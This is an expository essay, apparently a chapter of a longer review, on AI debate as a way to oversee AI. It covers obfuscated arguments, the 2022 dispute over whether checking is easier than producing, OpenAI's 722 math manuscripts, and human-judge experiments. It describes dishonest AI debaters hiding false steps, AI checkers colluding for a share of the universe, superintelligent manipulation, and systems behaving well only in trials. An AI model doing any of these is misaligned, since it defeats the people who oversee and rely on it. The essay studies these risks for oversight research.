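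Ambiguity was harder to fix. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. An honest debater limited to 250 characters often couldn't explain the switch to a judge new to the subject.

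The team's solution was cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant and show the judge the reply. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that best defends that part. If the copy gives the same answer each time it is asked, the honest debater attacks whichever part of the argument is false under that meaning. If the answers differ, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

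Barnes and colleagues give a small example with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, and that two of them are between 5 and 10. There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If "between" includes 5, the interval does contain two primes, but the debater can only reach a total of five by counting 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the interval contains only one prime. Cross-examination forces the debater to say which meaning it is using.

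Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead, or the debaters could go back to the ambiguous statement and replay the debate from there. In theory, cross-examination also extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose shortest proof may be exponentially long. This again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

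The new rules let a dishonest debater stall by repeatedly steering the debate back to the same question, so the team made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can make up the lost points by winning, while a dishonest debater looking for a flaw that doesn't exist keeps losing points.

Debates about probabilities needed a different scoring system. Suppose the honest probability of a claim is 98%, and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the debater whose probability is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes a rule that scores each debater by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Under a logarithmic version, the exaggeration gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses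 about 5.3 when it is false. The exaggeration therefore loses points on average, so the honest probability is the best one to give.

The team also had to screen its judges, because many of the people recruited online were inattentive or reasoned badly. It accepted only those who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition ensured that the judges knew less than the debaters.

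### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The problem the team couldn't fix had already turned up in an early debate, in which Elizabeth Barnes argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was sure that without friction they would squirt equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle (the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster) seemed to show that one pipe would squirt further even without friction. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

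By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that dishonest debaters could often create obfuscated arguments deliberately. In an obfuscated argument, a few false steps make the whole argument invalid, but the argument is too large for anyone to find those steps by looking at random, and neither debater knows where they are. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

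Barnes and Christiano first illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two secret primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors, other than itself if it were prime. The honest debater shows that a standard test identifies the number as composite, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues:

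1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than *X*.
3. So RSA-2048 has no prime factors.

The dishonest debater chooses *X* so that both debaters think the two premises are about equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but not which to attack. Anyone who could reliably tell which premise was false could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, and cryptography relies on such numbers being hard to factor. The dishonest debater can also say that one of the steps in the honest proof must be wrong but that it's hard to tell which.

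Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. If the proof contained a mistake, the dishonest debater should have been able to show it by now, but nobody should expect the honest debater to produce the factors. A judge could also learn to reject arguments that only divide up an enormous search.

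A judge's failure to find a flaw in a proof is weaker evidence that there isn't one when the proof is long or unfamiliar. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

The dishonest debater also doesn't need a famous hard problem. Suppose they have to defend a false claim *F*. They choose some claim *A* that both debaters think has a 50% chance of being true, and assert two things:

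1. *A*.
2. If *A*, then *F*.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If *A* is true, the conditional is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the conditional counts as true under the usual rules of formal logic. The honest debater doesn't know whether *A* is true and so can't tell which claim to attack.

The dishonest debater can then divide each of these in the same way. To defend *A*, they choose another uncertain claim *B* and assert "if *B*, then *A*" and "if (if *B*, then *A*), then *A*". Dividing the conditional the same way gives four subclaims, exactly one of which is false. Each round of division doubles the number of subclaims but leaves only one false, so after ten rounds 1,023 of the 1,024 subclaims are true.

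Few people would find a page of nested conditionals persuasive, but Barnes and Christiano also give a looser recipe for arguments in ordinary language. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it's wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then defends the subclaim with another chosen the same way, and so on many times. By the end, they are either defending something true or have a set of useful false claims to build on.

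The team used this method to write arguments for wrong answers to several physics questions, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They found no easier way to locate the flaw in each argument than going through every step. At the early divisions, they couldn't tell which half contained the flaw.

### The odds of finding one false step

Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is false. A debater who knows which step is false can always reach it in ten divisions by choosing the half that contains it each time. The judge then only has to check that step, which is how, under the theorem, a weak judge can settle a hard question.

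A debater who doesn't know where the false step is has to guess which half of the argument to pursue. To reach the false step, the debater must guess right ten times in a row, and the chance of that is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Shah and colleagues agree that an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess. The judge would do better to ignore the debate and check 20 steps at random, but this would find the false step only about 2% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finding it, the judge would need to check 922 steps.

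Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is as likely to have no false steps as to have one. If the honest debater guesses and the debate ends at a true step, the judge's confidence that the argument is sound should rise from 50% to 50.02%. Even after 20 random checks that find nothing wrong, a judge who makes no mistakes should be only 50.5% confident.

A person could check all 1,024 steps in a few days, and a model trained to imitate that person could do it much faster. Barnes and Christiano point out that debate is unnecessary in that case, because the debaters can write out their arguments in full and let the model check every step. Debate was attractive because it promised to handle much larger arguments. With 40 divisions instead of ten, an argument would have about a trillion steps. A debater who knew where the flaw was would need only 30 more moves to reach it, but checking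 every step would take a billion times as long.

The prime-counting example also fails when the debaters have limited abilities. Suppose both know the exact number of primes in a huge range but can only estimate the number in each part. The dishonest debater claims eight too many, adds about four to the estimate for each half, then about two to the estimate for each quarter, and so on. Once the intervals are small enough for the debaters to count, nearly all of the claimed counts are correct. If the dishonest debater has spread eight mistakes over 1,024 intervals, an opponent who guesses where to look will reach one of them less than 1% of the time.

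### Why honest arguments look the same

A judge who rejected every long argument that would fail if a single step were false would also reject some honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano tried to write out the full case for correct answers to some of their physics questions in terms a judge could follow. One argument had about 30 steps when it was less than half finished. Another had more than 20 when they had fully worked out just one branch.

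Such an argument also requires high confidence in each step. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 37%. A 1,024-step argument has a 90% chance of containing no false steps only if each step has about a 99.99% chance of being true. In the team's honest arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small point to favour the right side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably an unreasonable requirement.

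Suppose one debater presents a long argument and says that it's very unlikely to contain a mistake, while the other says that it probably does but can't say where. If the argument is sound, every step the judge checks will be true. If it's obfuscated, almost every step will be. So the judge sees much the same thing in both cases, and a dishonest debater can exploit this by claiming that a sound argument contains an error somewhere.

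No simple rule for the judge solves this. If arguments stand until somebody finds a flaw, obfuscated arguments win, but if a debater can defeat an argument just by saying it has a flaw somewhere, long sound arguments lose. Awarding a draw doesn't help much. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw, and a system that can always draw by being dishonest has little reason to become honest.

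Readers of Barnes and Christiano suggested several solutions. One was to have both debaters write out their whole case at the start, so that each could quote unsupported or contradictory statements from the other's. Barnes agreed that this would work for arguments short enough to write out, and thought that real debates should probably look something like it. Another suggestion was to hold a separate debate about whether an argument was obfuscated. Barnes saw this as the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be too hard to explain. For example, after solving hundreds of similar problems, a physicist may feel that one approach is clean and another is messy, but have no argument for this that a layperson could check.

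The honest debater has a good answer if they can convince the judge that the other side would have found a flaw if there was one. This is a problem for the RSA-2048 example, because the judge could see that one task was much easier than the other. In an unfamiliar part of physics, the judge may have no idea how hard it is to find a mistake.

### What the judge can still trust

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people should trust a large argument only if checking random parts of it would reveal a flaw. That requires the argument to be either small enough to search or robust, meaning that a few false steps wouldn't make its conclusion wrong. Suppose a 1,024-step argument reaches the right conclusion unless at least 100 steps are false. If its conclusion is wrong, checking 20 random steps will find a false one at least 87% of the time. In an argument of the same length with a single false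 step, 20 checks would find it 2% of the time.

The judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own limited computing power, which is a much weaker guarantee than the theorem's. In complexity terms, the range of debate shrinks from PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination, to MA, which is roughly the class of questions that can be settled by a single proof short enough for the judge to read, with random checks allowed.

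Barnes and Christiano think debate may still let people verify arguments too large for them to understand on their own, as long as those arguments are small compared with the computation used in training. But they expect many important decisions to depend on arguments that are neither small nor robust enough.

Part of the reason is that experts often know things that they can't justify to a layperson step by step. A doctor may be right to be 90% confident in a diagnosis because the patient's case resembles hundreds of earlier ones. To give a layperson the same confidence, the doctor might have to explain many medical concepts and why each can be trusted, and some of that trust comes from experience rather than argument. The full explanation could be so long that the doctor wouldn't notice a mistake in it. Hardwig concluded that laypeople should defer in such cases, but debate was meant to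 let people supervise AI systems without trusting them first.

An AI system may know many things in this way. It may use a rule of thumb because it worked on millions of training examples, most of which the system can't recall. In principle, a debater could defend the rule by saying how well it did on each half of the training data, then on each quarter, and so on. But a system that remembers only the rule couldn't say which half of a false report about the rule's performance was wrong. So an obfuscated argument can succeed even when the honest debater knows the right answer, if the debater's reasons for believing it don't help find the flaw in the argument.

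The evidence that obfuscation works in practice is fairly thin. In *Debate and Imitative Generalization with Beth Barnes*, a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written some obfuscated arguments, looked them over and judged that a person could get good at making them, but they hadn't systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. She also thought she might be able to spot a suspicious argument in mechanics, where arguments from energy are usually simpler, but not in quantum physics.

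The theoretical case is stronger. The example with nested conditionals shows that a debater can hide one falsehood among as many truths as they like, provided there are enough claims whose truth the opponent doesn't know. It doesn't show that judges would accept such arguments or that systems trained on debate would learn to produce them. Later researchers have nonetheless treated the problem as serious, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls it a major obstacle for earlier research on debate.

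Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted kind of argument in which debaters can reliably find flaws, as several debate protocols since 2023 have tried to do. Or they could find reasons to trust what a model has learned from its training data without making it defend each answer in a debate. Christiano had already begun work on this second approach, which he called "learning the prior". The idea is, roughly, to have people judge the general assumptions a model uses to interpret its data, instead of the long arguments it gives for its conclusions.

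## 2022: the dispute over whether checking is easier than producing

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that debate couldn't settle arguments whose flaws neither side can find. People might still be able to judge much of what a superhuman system produces, because recognising a good result is often easier than producing one. In 2022, three writers on AI risk disagreed about how much that helps.

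### Why people might be unable to check a useful plan

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists reasons to expect that a superhuman AI will kill everyone, and several of them concern human judgment. One is that people who rate an AI system's answers make predictable errors, so a system that learns to predict the ratings also learns which wrong answers people will rate highly.

His argument about plans applies even to people who make no such errors. He thinks humanity will need an AI system to carry out a "pivotal act", a task large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

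1. People need an AI system only for a plan they couldn't have made themselves.
2. Such a plan works because of facts that the system knows and people don't.
3. People who don't know those facts can't work out what the plan will do.
4. So people can't check any plan that is worth asking for.

It follows that if you can foresee everything a system's plan will do, the system is weaker than people in that field. Yudkowsky adds that even if a human only as clever as you were trying to fool you, you couldn't foresee everything their plan would do.

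He compares such a plan to an air conditioner. Somebody in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for one and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physics that nobody knew yet. He expects persuasion by a superintelligence to work the same way, because people understand their own minds poorly and minds are subject to illusions, hypnosis and mania. A superintelligence might not be able to beat a person at tic-tac-toe, but it could probably manipulate one by a method that the person wouldn't understand even after seeing it.

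Optical illusions illustrate this, but they also suggest a defence. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal to somebody who knows the trick, but measuring them with a ruler will show that they are equal. So a judge whose impressions are unreliable may do better with a test that doesn't depend on them.

Yudkowsky thinks that people could solve the problem in a hundred years if they had unlimited retries, but that the first serious failure with a powerful enough system would kill everyone.

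### Recognising what you couldn't have found

Two weeks later, Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, called the claim that people couldn't verify such work "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

This rejects the third line of the argument. People can often confirm a fact they didn't know once somebody tells them. When a reader asked for examples, Christiano said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains what they observe far more easily than they could have invented it. Testing a quantum computer is also much easier than building one.

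It is often easier to check that a plan does what you wanted than to check that it does nothing else. Someone given an air conditioner in the thirteenth century could have felt that it cooled the room without understanding how. But they couldn't have told whether it would poison them, as leaking refrigerators did to some families in the 1920s, when manufacturers used toxic gases such as methyl chloride.

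Christiano rejects the first line too, because he doubts that safety depends on one enormous act. In his view, AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, for example by helping with alignment research, which aims to make them do what people intend. He expects them to suggest ideas, point out problems and propose changes well before they are catastrophically dangerous, and people could check much of that work piece by piece.

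Christiano also disagrees with Yudkowsky about when systems will become dangerously persuasive. Yudkowsky seems to expect any system capable of a pivotal act to be very good at manipulating people, which would make it pointless to have such systems debate. Christiano thinks systems could become superhuman at research first, because developers will train them mainly for research, give them research tools and have many of them work together, whereas a system trying to manipulate people to win a debate will often be working alone. He also believes, though only "very weakly", that humans may be easier to beat at research because they didn't evolve to do it. If he is right, there will be a period when AI systems do useful research that people can still judge, but his argument doesn't show how long it will last.

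The two also disagree about using AI systems to check each other. Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently capable systems would make a deal. For example, a system proposing a dangerous design could promise the checker half the universe for letting it through. Christiano replies that developers needn't rely on the systems' incentives, because they can search for a system that raises compelling objections to the others' proposals. But a compelling objection can be wrong, so Christiano's approach works only if people can check the objections.

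Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky about much of the danger. He accepts that systems will learn the errors of the people who rate them, and that some harmful actions may have no consequences people can recognise for many years. Both think people can be fooled, but they disagree about how much useful work people can check before that happens.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought Christiano's examples were unusually easy. In most fields, he argued, much of an expert's skill lies in knowing which questions to ask, so a layperson can't check the work properly. Someone who hires a programmer can see that the program runs, but may not think to ask how hard it will be for the next programmer to change.

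In December 2022, he added an argument from theoretical computer science. The intuition that checking is easier than finding comes largely from problems in NP, where solutions are easy to check by definition, so these problems don't show that checking is easier in general. Outside NP, checking can be harder than finding. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

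Christiano replied with an analogy about a pile of sand. If somebody asks you for a pile more than six inches tall, you can easily make one of twelve inches. Checking that a 6.0000001-inch pile is tall enough would take very precise instruments, but the person who asked can tell you to make it taller. In the same way, a judge can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop.

Wentworth answered that this might not work against someone trying to deceive the judge, because they will look for a program that seems obviously fine. He also thought everyday checks such as peer review seem easy only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error carried the death penalty. Christiano said nobody would feel competent to write one under that rule either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for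 delegating work to AI.

Christiano accepted that someone defending software has to search all of it for a flaw that an attacker could hide anywhere. But he argued that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, and that a second AI system could do this. He had looked at entries to a contest for malicious C code that appears innocent, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once somebody explained them. Wentworth replied that people wouldn't notice the cases where even an explained flaw is hard to confirm, and suggested that juries often face such cases. Christiano proposed looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. With software, a person can also confirm a flaw by carrying out the attack.

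Christiano is right about flaws that somebody can demonstrate. A working attack on a program, for example, doesn't need an eloquent explanation. But finding and fixing some flaws doesn't show that none remain, and obfuscated arguments are a problem because the second system can't find the flaw either. Sending back everything unclear also limits the judge to work that is clearly good, and Yudkowsky would say that none of that work is powerful enough to matter.

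Programming has since provided some evidence for Wentworth's side. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that when AI systems write code, verifying their solutions has become harder than producing them, because any test is only a proxy for what people want, which they rarely specify fully.

How far eloquence can mislead a judge depends on what kind of claim the judge has to check.

### Claims that carry their own test

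*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second, because the judge only has to multiply the two factors and compare the result with the original number. A system could write fifty pages defending wrong factors, but their product still wouldn't match, so it could mislead the judge only by persuading them to skip the multiplication.

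A judge can easily test the claim only if the system provides the factors. Without them, it would be very hard to check even that the number is a product of two primes. Similarly, in Wentworth's example, somebody who writes a program that stops usually knows why it stops, and the judge can demand the reason along with the program.

Some claims are much easier to check if they are true than if they are false, or the reverse. Two lines of a conference timetable can be enough to prove that it has a conflict, but proving that it has none requires checking the whole timetable. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, while anybody can quickly check that it works. A quick check can confirm that the photos load, but it can't rule out a flaw that would let someone steal the passwords.

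### Formal proof

Someone reading a mathematical proof in ordinary language has to decide whether each step follows and can miss a mistake, as the readers of Kempe's map-colouring proof did. A formal proof spells out every step in a language precise enough for a computer program, such as the widely used Lean, to check. At Lean's core is a small checker that accepts a step only if the rules of logic allow it, so fine writing has no effect on the result, and long proofs don't lead to errors from fatigue as they can with a human reader.

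The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by exactly 2. If an AI system proved in Lean that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by *at most* 2, the checker would rightly accept the proof. But the result would be trivial, because the statement doesn't require the two primes to be different, and every prime differs from itself by 0.

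Other mismatches are harder to notice. In Lean's arithmetic for natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, and so does any number divided by 0. These conventions are convenient for programmers, but they can give a formula a meaning a mathematician wouldn't expect. A research-level statement may also depend on dozens of definitions, and an error in any of them can change the theorem.

The system can still persuade the judge of something wrong at this point, because it may also write the explanation of what its formal statement means. But checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof, since a thousand-page proof may establish a three-line statement. The judge can also test the definitions on familiar cases, such as by confirming that a definition of "prime" includes 7 and excludes 9. A Lean command lists the axioms that a proof relies on, so a system can't hide an extra assumption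 among them.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's recent work in mathematics is a large test of this division of labour. In February 2026, its *Our First Proof submissions* presented a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

OpenAI then released far more for the experts to review. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and on 6 October published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. One contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel hasn't endorsed the findings.

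Many of the results came with Lean proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain problems and promised to correct them quickly. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version, which leaves the rest for people to check.

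The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). OpenAI said its own audit found the problems, and a company representative estimated that it had released about half of the results without full verification (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*).

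These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the error rate was unknown because nobody had checked all the rest. A proof checker would catch a sign error in a formal proof. But some of the revisions changed statements and hypotheses, and a proof checker can't determine whether these match what the mathematicians wanted. Independent checking had barely begun in the first days after the release, and International Business Times notes that experts usually need months or years to accept a major result.

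Few of the mathematicians' complaints were about the papers being too persuasive. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The mathematician also asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and it replied that the result was "a serious hallucination", a claim that a reader who can't follow the proof would also have to check.

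Christiano's point does hold for some mathematics when it is formalised. According to Mint, OpenAI said in September that its model had spent about 88 hours finding a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. By these figures, checking the solution took about a fifth as long as producing it, but they don't include the time outside mathematicians will need to confirm that the formal statement is the right one.

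### Checking without understanding

When there is no formal proof, the scoring method of Zhang and colleagues sometimes lets a person accept a claim without understanding how the system reached it. As with the timetable, the guarantee requires known limits on how often a false claim passes a check and how often the person makes a mistake. The claim and the records it refers to must also not change during the review, and the person must reject any claim still undecided when time runs out. To be reasonably sure of accepting true claims as well, the person needs enough time for the checks and a system that usually answers adequately.

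If the conference organizer follows up on suspicious entries, which seems more sensible than drawing requirements at random, a persuasive system could use its answers to steer the organizer away from the real conflict. Zhang and colleagues allow such questions if every round has a fixed chance of being a random draw instead. The guarantee then depends only on the random draws. If half the rounds on average go to follow-up questions, an organizer looking for one failing requirement among 200 needs 1,197 rounds instead of 598 to limit the risk of missing it to 5%.

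A proof checker does much better than random draws because it should never pass a false formal statement. The remaining risk is that the person makes a mistake. If they must confirm that the formal statement matches the original claim, and they do this correctly 90% of the time, a false claim could still get through up to 10% of the time, however reliable the checker is.

### Plans

Some claims can be tested only by their consequences. Suppose a chess program predicts that its next move will force checkmate in three. If the opponent has 30 legal replies each time, a patient person can check all 900 possibilities. For checkmate in ten, there are about 20 trillion. The person can still play the move and see what happens, and the program's explanation won't affect whether the move wins.

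Real-world plans are harder to check because nobody can list all the possible responses and people often can't undo their actions. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls verification an important part of AI safety work but warns against overstating what it can do. A formal proof that a plan works relies on a description of the world, and somebody still has to check whether that description is accurate.

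Trials help when they are small and their results arrive quickly. Engineers can park loaded lorries on a new bridge and measure how far it bends, which the designer's arguments can't change. But the test won't show how badly the steel will have corroded in fifty years. An eloquent designer can also influence which tests the engineers run and whether they open the bridge before the results are in.

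Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger for plans than for mathematics, at least when the first failure would be fatal. Christiano agrees that people would have to get the first critical attempt right, but expects them to learn a lot from earlier experiments and failures. That is plausible for failures that weaker systems also show, but experiments would help less if a system behaved well in every trial because it expected the trial to end.

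### Moral and strategic judgments

Other claims can be tested only by weighing the reasons, and persuasive wording can change the verdict even if every statement is true. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read that the certain option would let 400 people die, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

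Everyone in the experiment could have checked the arithmetic. A judge who saw both descriptions would at least notice that they were equivalent, so an opposing debater could help by supplying the missing one. But the judge would still have to decide how much to value certainty, and no later event would show whether that decision was correct.

Christiano thinks evaluating work is easier than producing it even in areas like philosophy and futurism, especially if the work has to come with a convincing justification. But a persuasive system can also give a convincing justification for a false conclusion. Alignment research, where he most wants AI systems to help, depends partly on judgments like those in philosophy and futurism. People can rerun an experiment and check a theorem, but they also have to judge whether the results will still hold for a much more capable system, and they may have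 to do this before anyone can safely build one.

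## 2022 to 2026: experiments with people and models judging debates

The 2022 dispute was about how much people can check, but neither side had measured it. Researchers have since run experiments in which a judge chooses between two answers, hears AI systems or other people argue about them, and often gets to choose again. The researchers know which answer is right and count how often the judge picks it. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the adviser therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing.

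### Debates about a text the judge can't see

The first experiments used reading comprehension questions that were hard to answer without reading the whole of a long story or article. Researchers gave the debaters much better access to the text than the judge had, which gave the debaters an advantage even if everyone was equally clever.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debate with human writers, who argued for right and wrong answers to questions about a text. The arguments didn't make judges more accurate, even after a second round in which the writers answered each other. Judges were more accurate when they simply saw excerpts that someone had picked from the text.

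Longer debates helped judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The debaters were skilled humans who could support their points with quotations that the software checked against the hidden text. Judges were right after 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the mistakes in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence and no opponent was there to bring it up. The judges also found consultancies much harder, partly because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying.

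*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. People chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one, while weaker models acting as judges did so 76% and 48% of the time. More persuasive debaters raised accuracy further. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants lowered accuracy, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right. So an eloquent adviser may be much less dangerous with an equally eloquent opponent, at least when the two are arguing about a text.

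But verified quotations make the judge's task much easier. Suppose the question is why a sailor left his ship, and one sentence of the story gives the reason. The honest debater quotes that sentence, software confirms that it is in the story, and the judge understands it. The dishonest debater can quote other sentences or claim that this one is sarcastic, but can't invent a sentence that gives a different reason. The judge lacks only the relevant passage, and could answer the question alone if given the text and an hour to read it.

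A judge who faces a better reasoner may be unable to evaluate an argument even with all of it in view. In the physics debates that Barnes's team ran, a judge could read every word of the argument from Bernoulli's principle and still not know whether it was wrong, and no quotation would have settled the question. Michael and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to gaps in reasoning or persuasive skill, and that some arguments might be too complex for the judge to understand. They also think their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have worked, or given up too easily.

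In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate without a hidden text, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. Weaker models judged stronger ones and could see the whole problem. Debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, add that debate's advantage shrinks in the reading task once the judge can see the text. This suggests that some of the early gains came from finding evidence rather than from judging arguments better.

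### Judges who start with an opinion

A judge has no strong feelings about a story they haven't read, but on other subjects they may show confirmation bias, favouring information that fits what they already believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman and colleagues, tested this with claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

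The experiment had 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and cited sources that the researchers had supplied. Judges could ask questions over three rounds, and a session took about 11 minutes. There were 448 debates and 448 sessions with a consultant, on 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles.

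Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy reduced accuracy most among judges with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 55.9%. These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates.

Sceptical judges improved from 62.0% to 69.0% after debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% after consultancy. The difference between 69.0% and 64.3% may be due to chance. The main text gives it a p-value of 0.2, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five if the two procedures worked equally well, but a figure caption gives a much smaller value.

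The most worrying results come from consultants who argued against the judge's first answer. They persuaded 75% of judges to switch when the consultant was right and 51% when it was wrong. A switch therefore multiplied the odds that the new answer was correct by only about 1.5. That ratio is much closer to the more skilled arguer's in the earlier example of 200 conclusions than to the less skilled one's, even though the model was not a superhuman persuader. Because most judges had started out right, more of those who switched ended up with a wrong answer than with a right one.

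Consultancy also made judges overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the truth, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always said "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

The models mostly presented conflicting evidence and rarely tried to build rapport or tell moving stories. The judges who went wrong were mainly responding to the kind of argument people should respond to, so it is hard to protect them by warning them about emotional manipulation.

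### An adviser who is usually right

People mostly consult AI systems that are right more than half the time. Deferring to such a system is a good strategy, but it makes the system's errors harder to notice. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this case by telling participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always. This is more realistic than using a consultant who is wrong half the time, though that design is convenient for an experiment.

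In the first of two experiments described in the paper's 2025 preprint, 192 people discussed hard questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. With a model that is right 75% of the time, a loss of three percentage points on the questions it gets right would cancel a gain of nine points on the others.

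In the other experiment, participants read a long answer from the model and then researched the question online. The model also gave one group guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

The participants could look up anything they liked, so this result counts against the idea that people can protect themselves by checking what they are able to check. One possible explanation is that a long wrong answer still contains many true statements, and each one a person confirms makes the rest look more reliable, as happened with the conference timetable. But Recchia and colleagues tested only two simple procedures, and they say that we can learn little about scalable oversight in general from their results.

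Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment with a more hopeful result. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model could alone. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. Suppose somebody knows 40% of the answers and asks a model that is right 70% of the time about the rest. Together they score 82% without anyone judging an argument. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the same strategy scores 99.4%, only 0.4 percentage points more than the model alone.

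Recchia and colleagues found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. They may have talked longer because those questions were harder, so this doesn't show that conversation misled them. But it also doesn't support the theory that participants did well by cross-examining the model.

### Debate without a text

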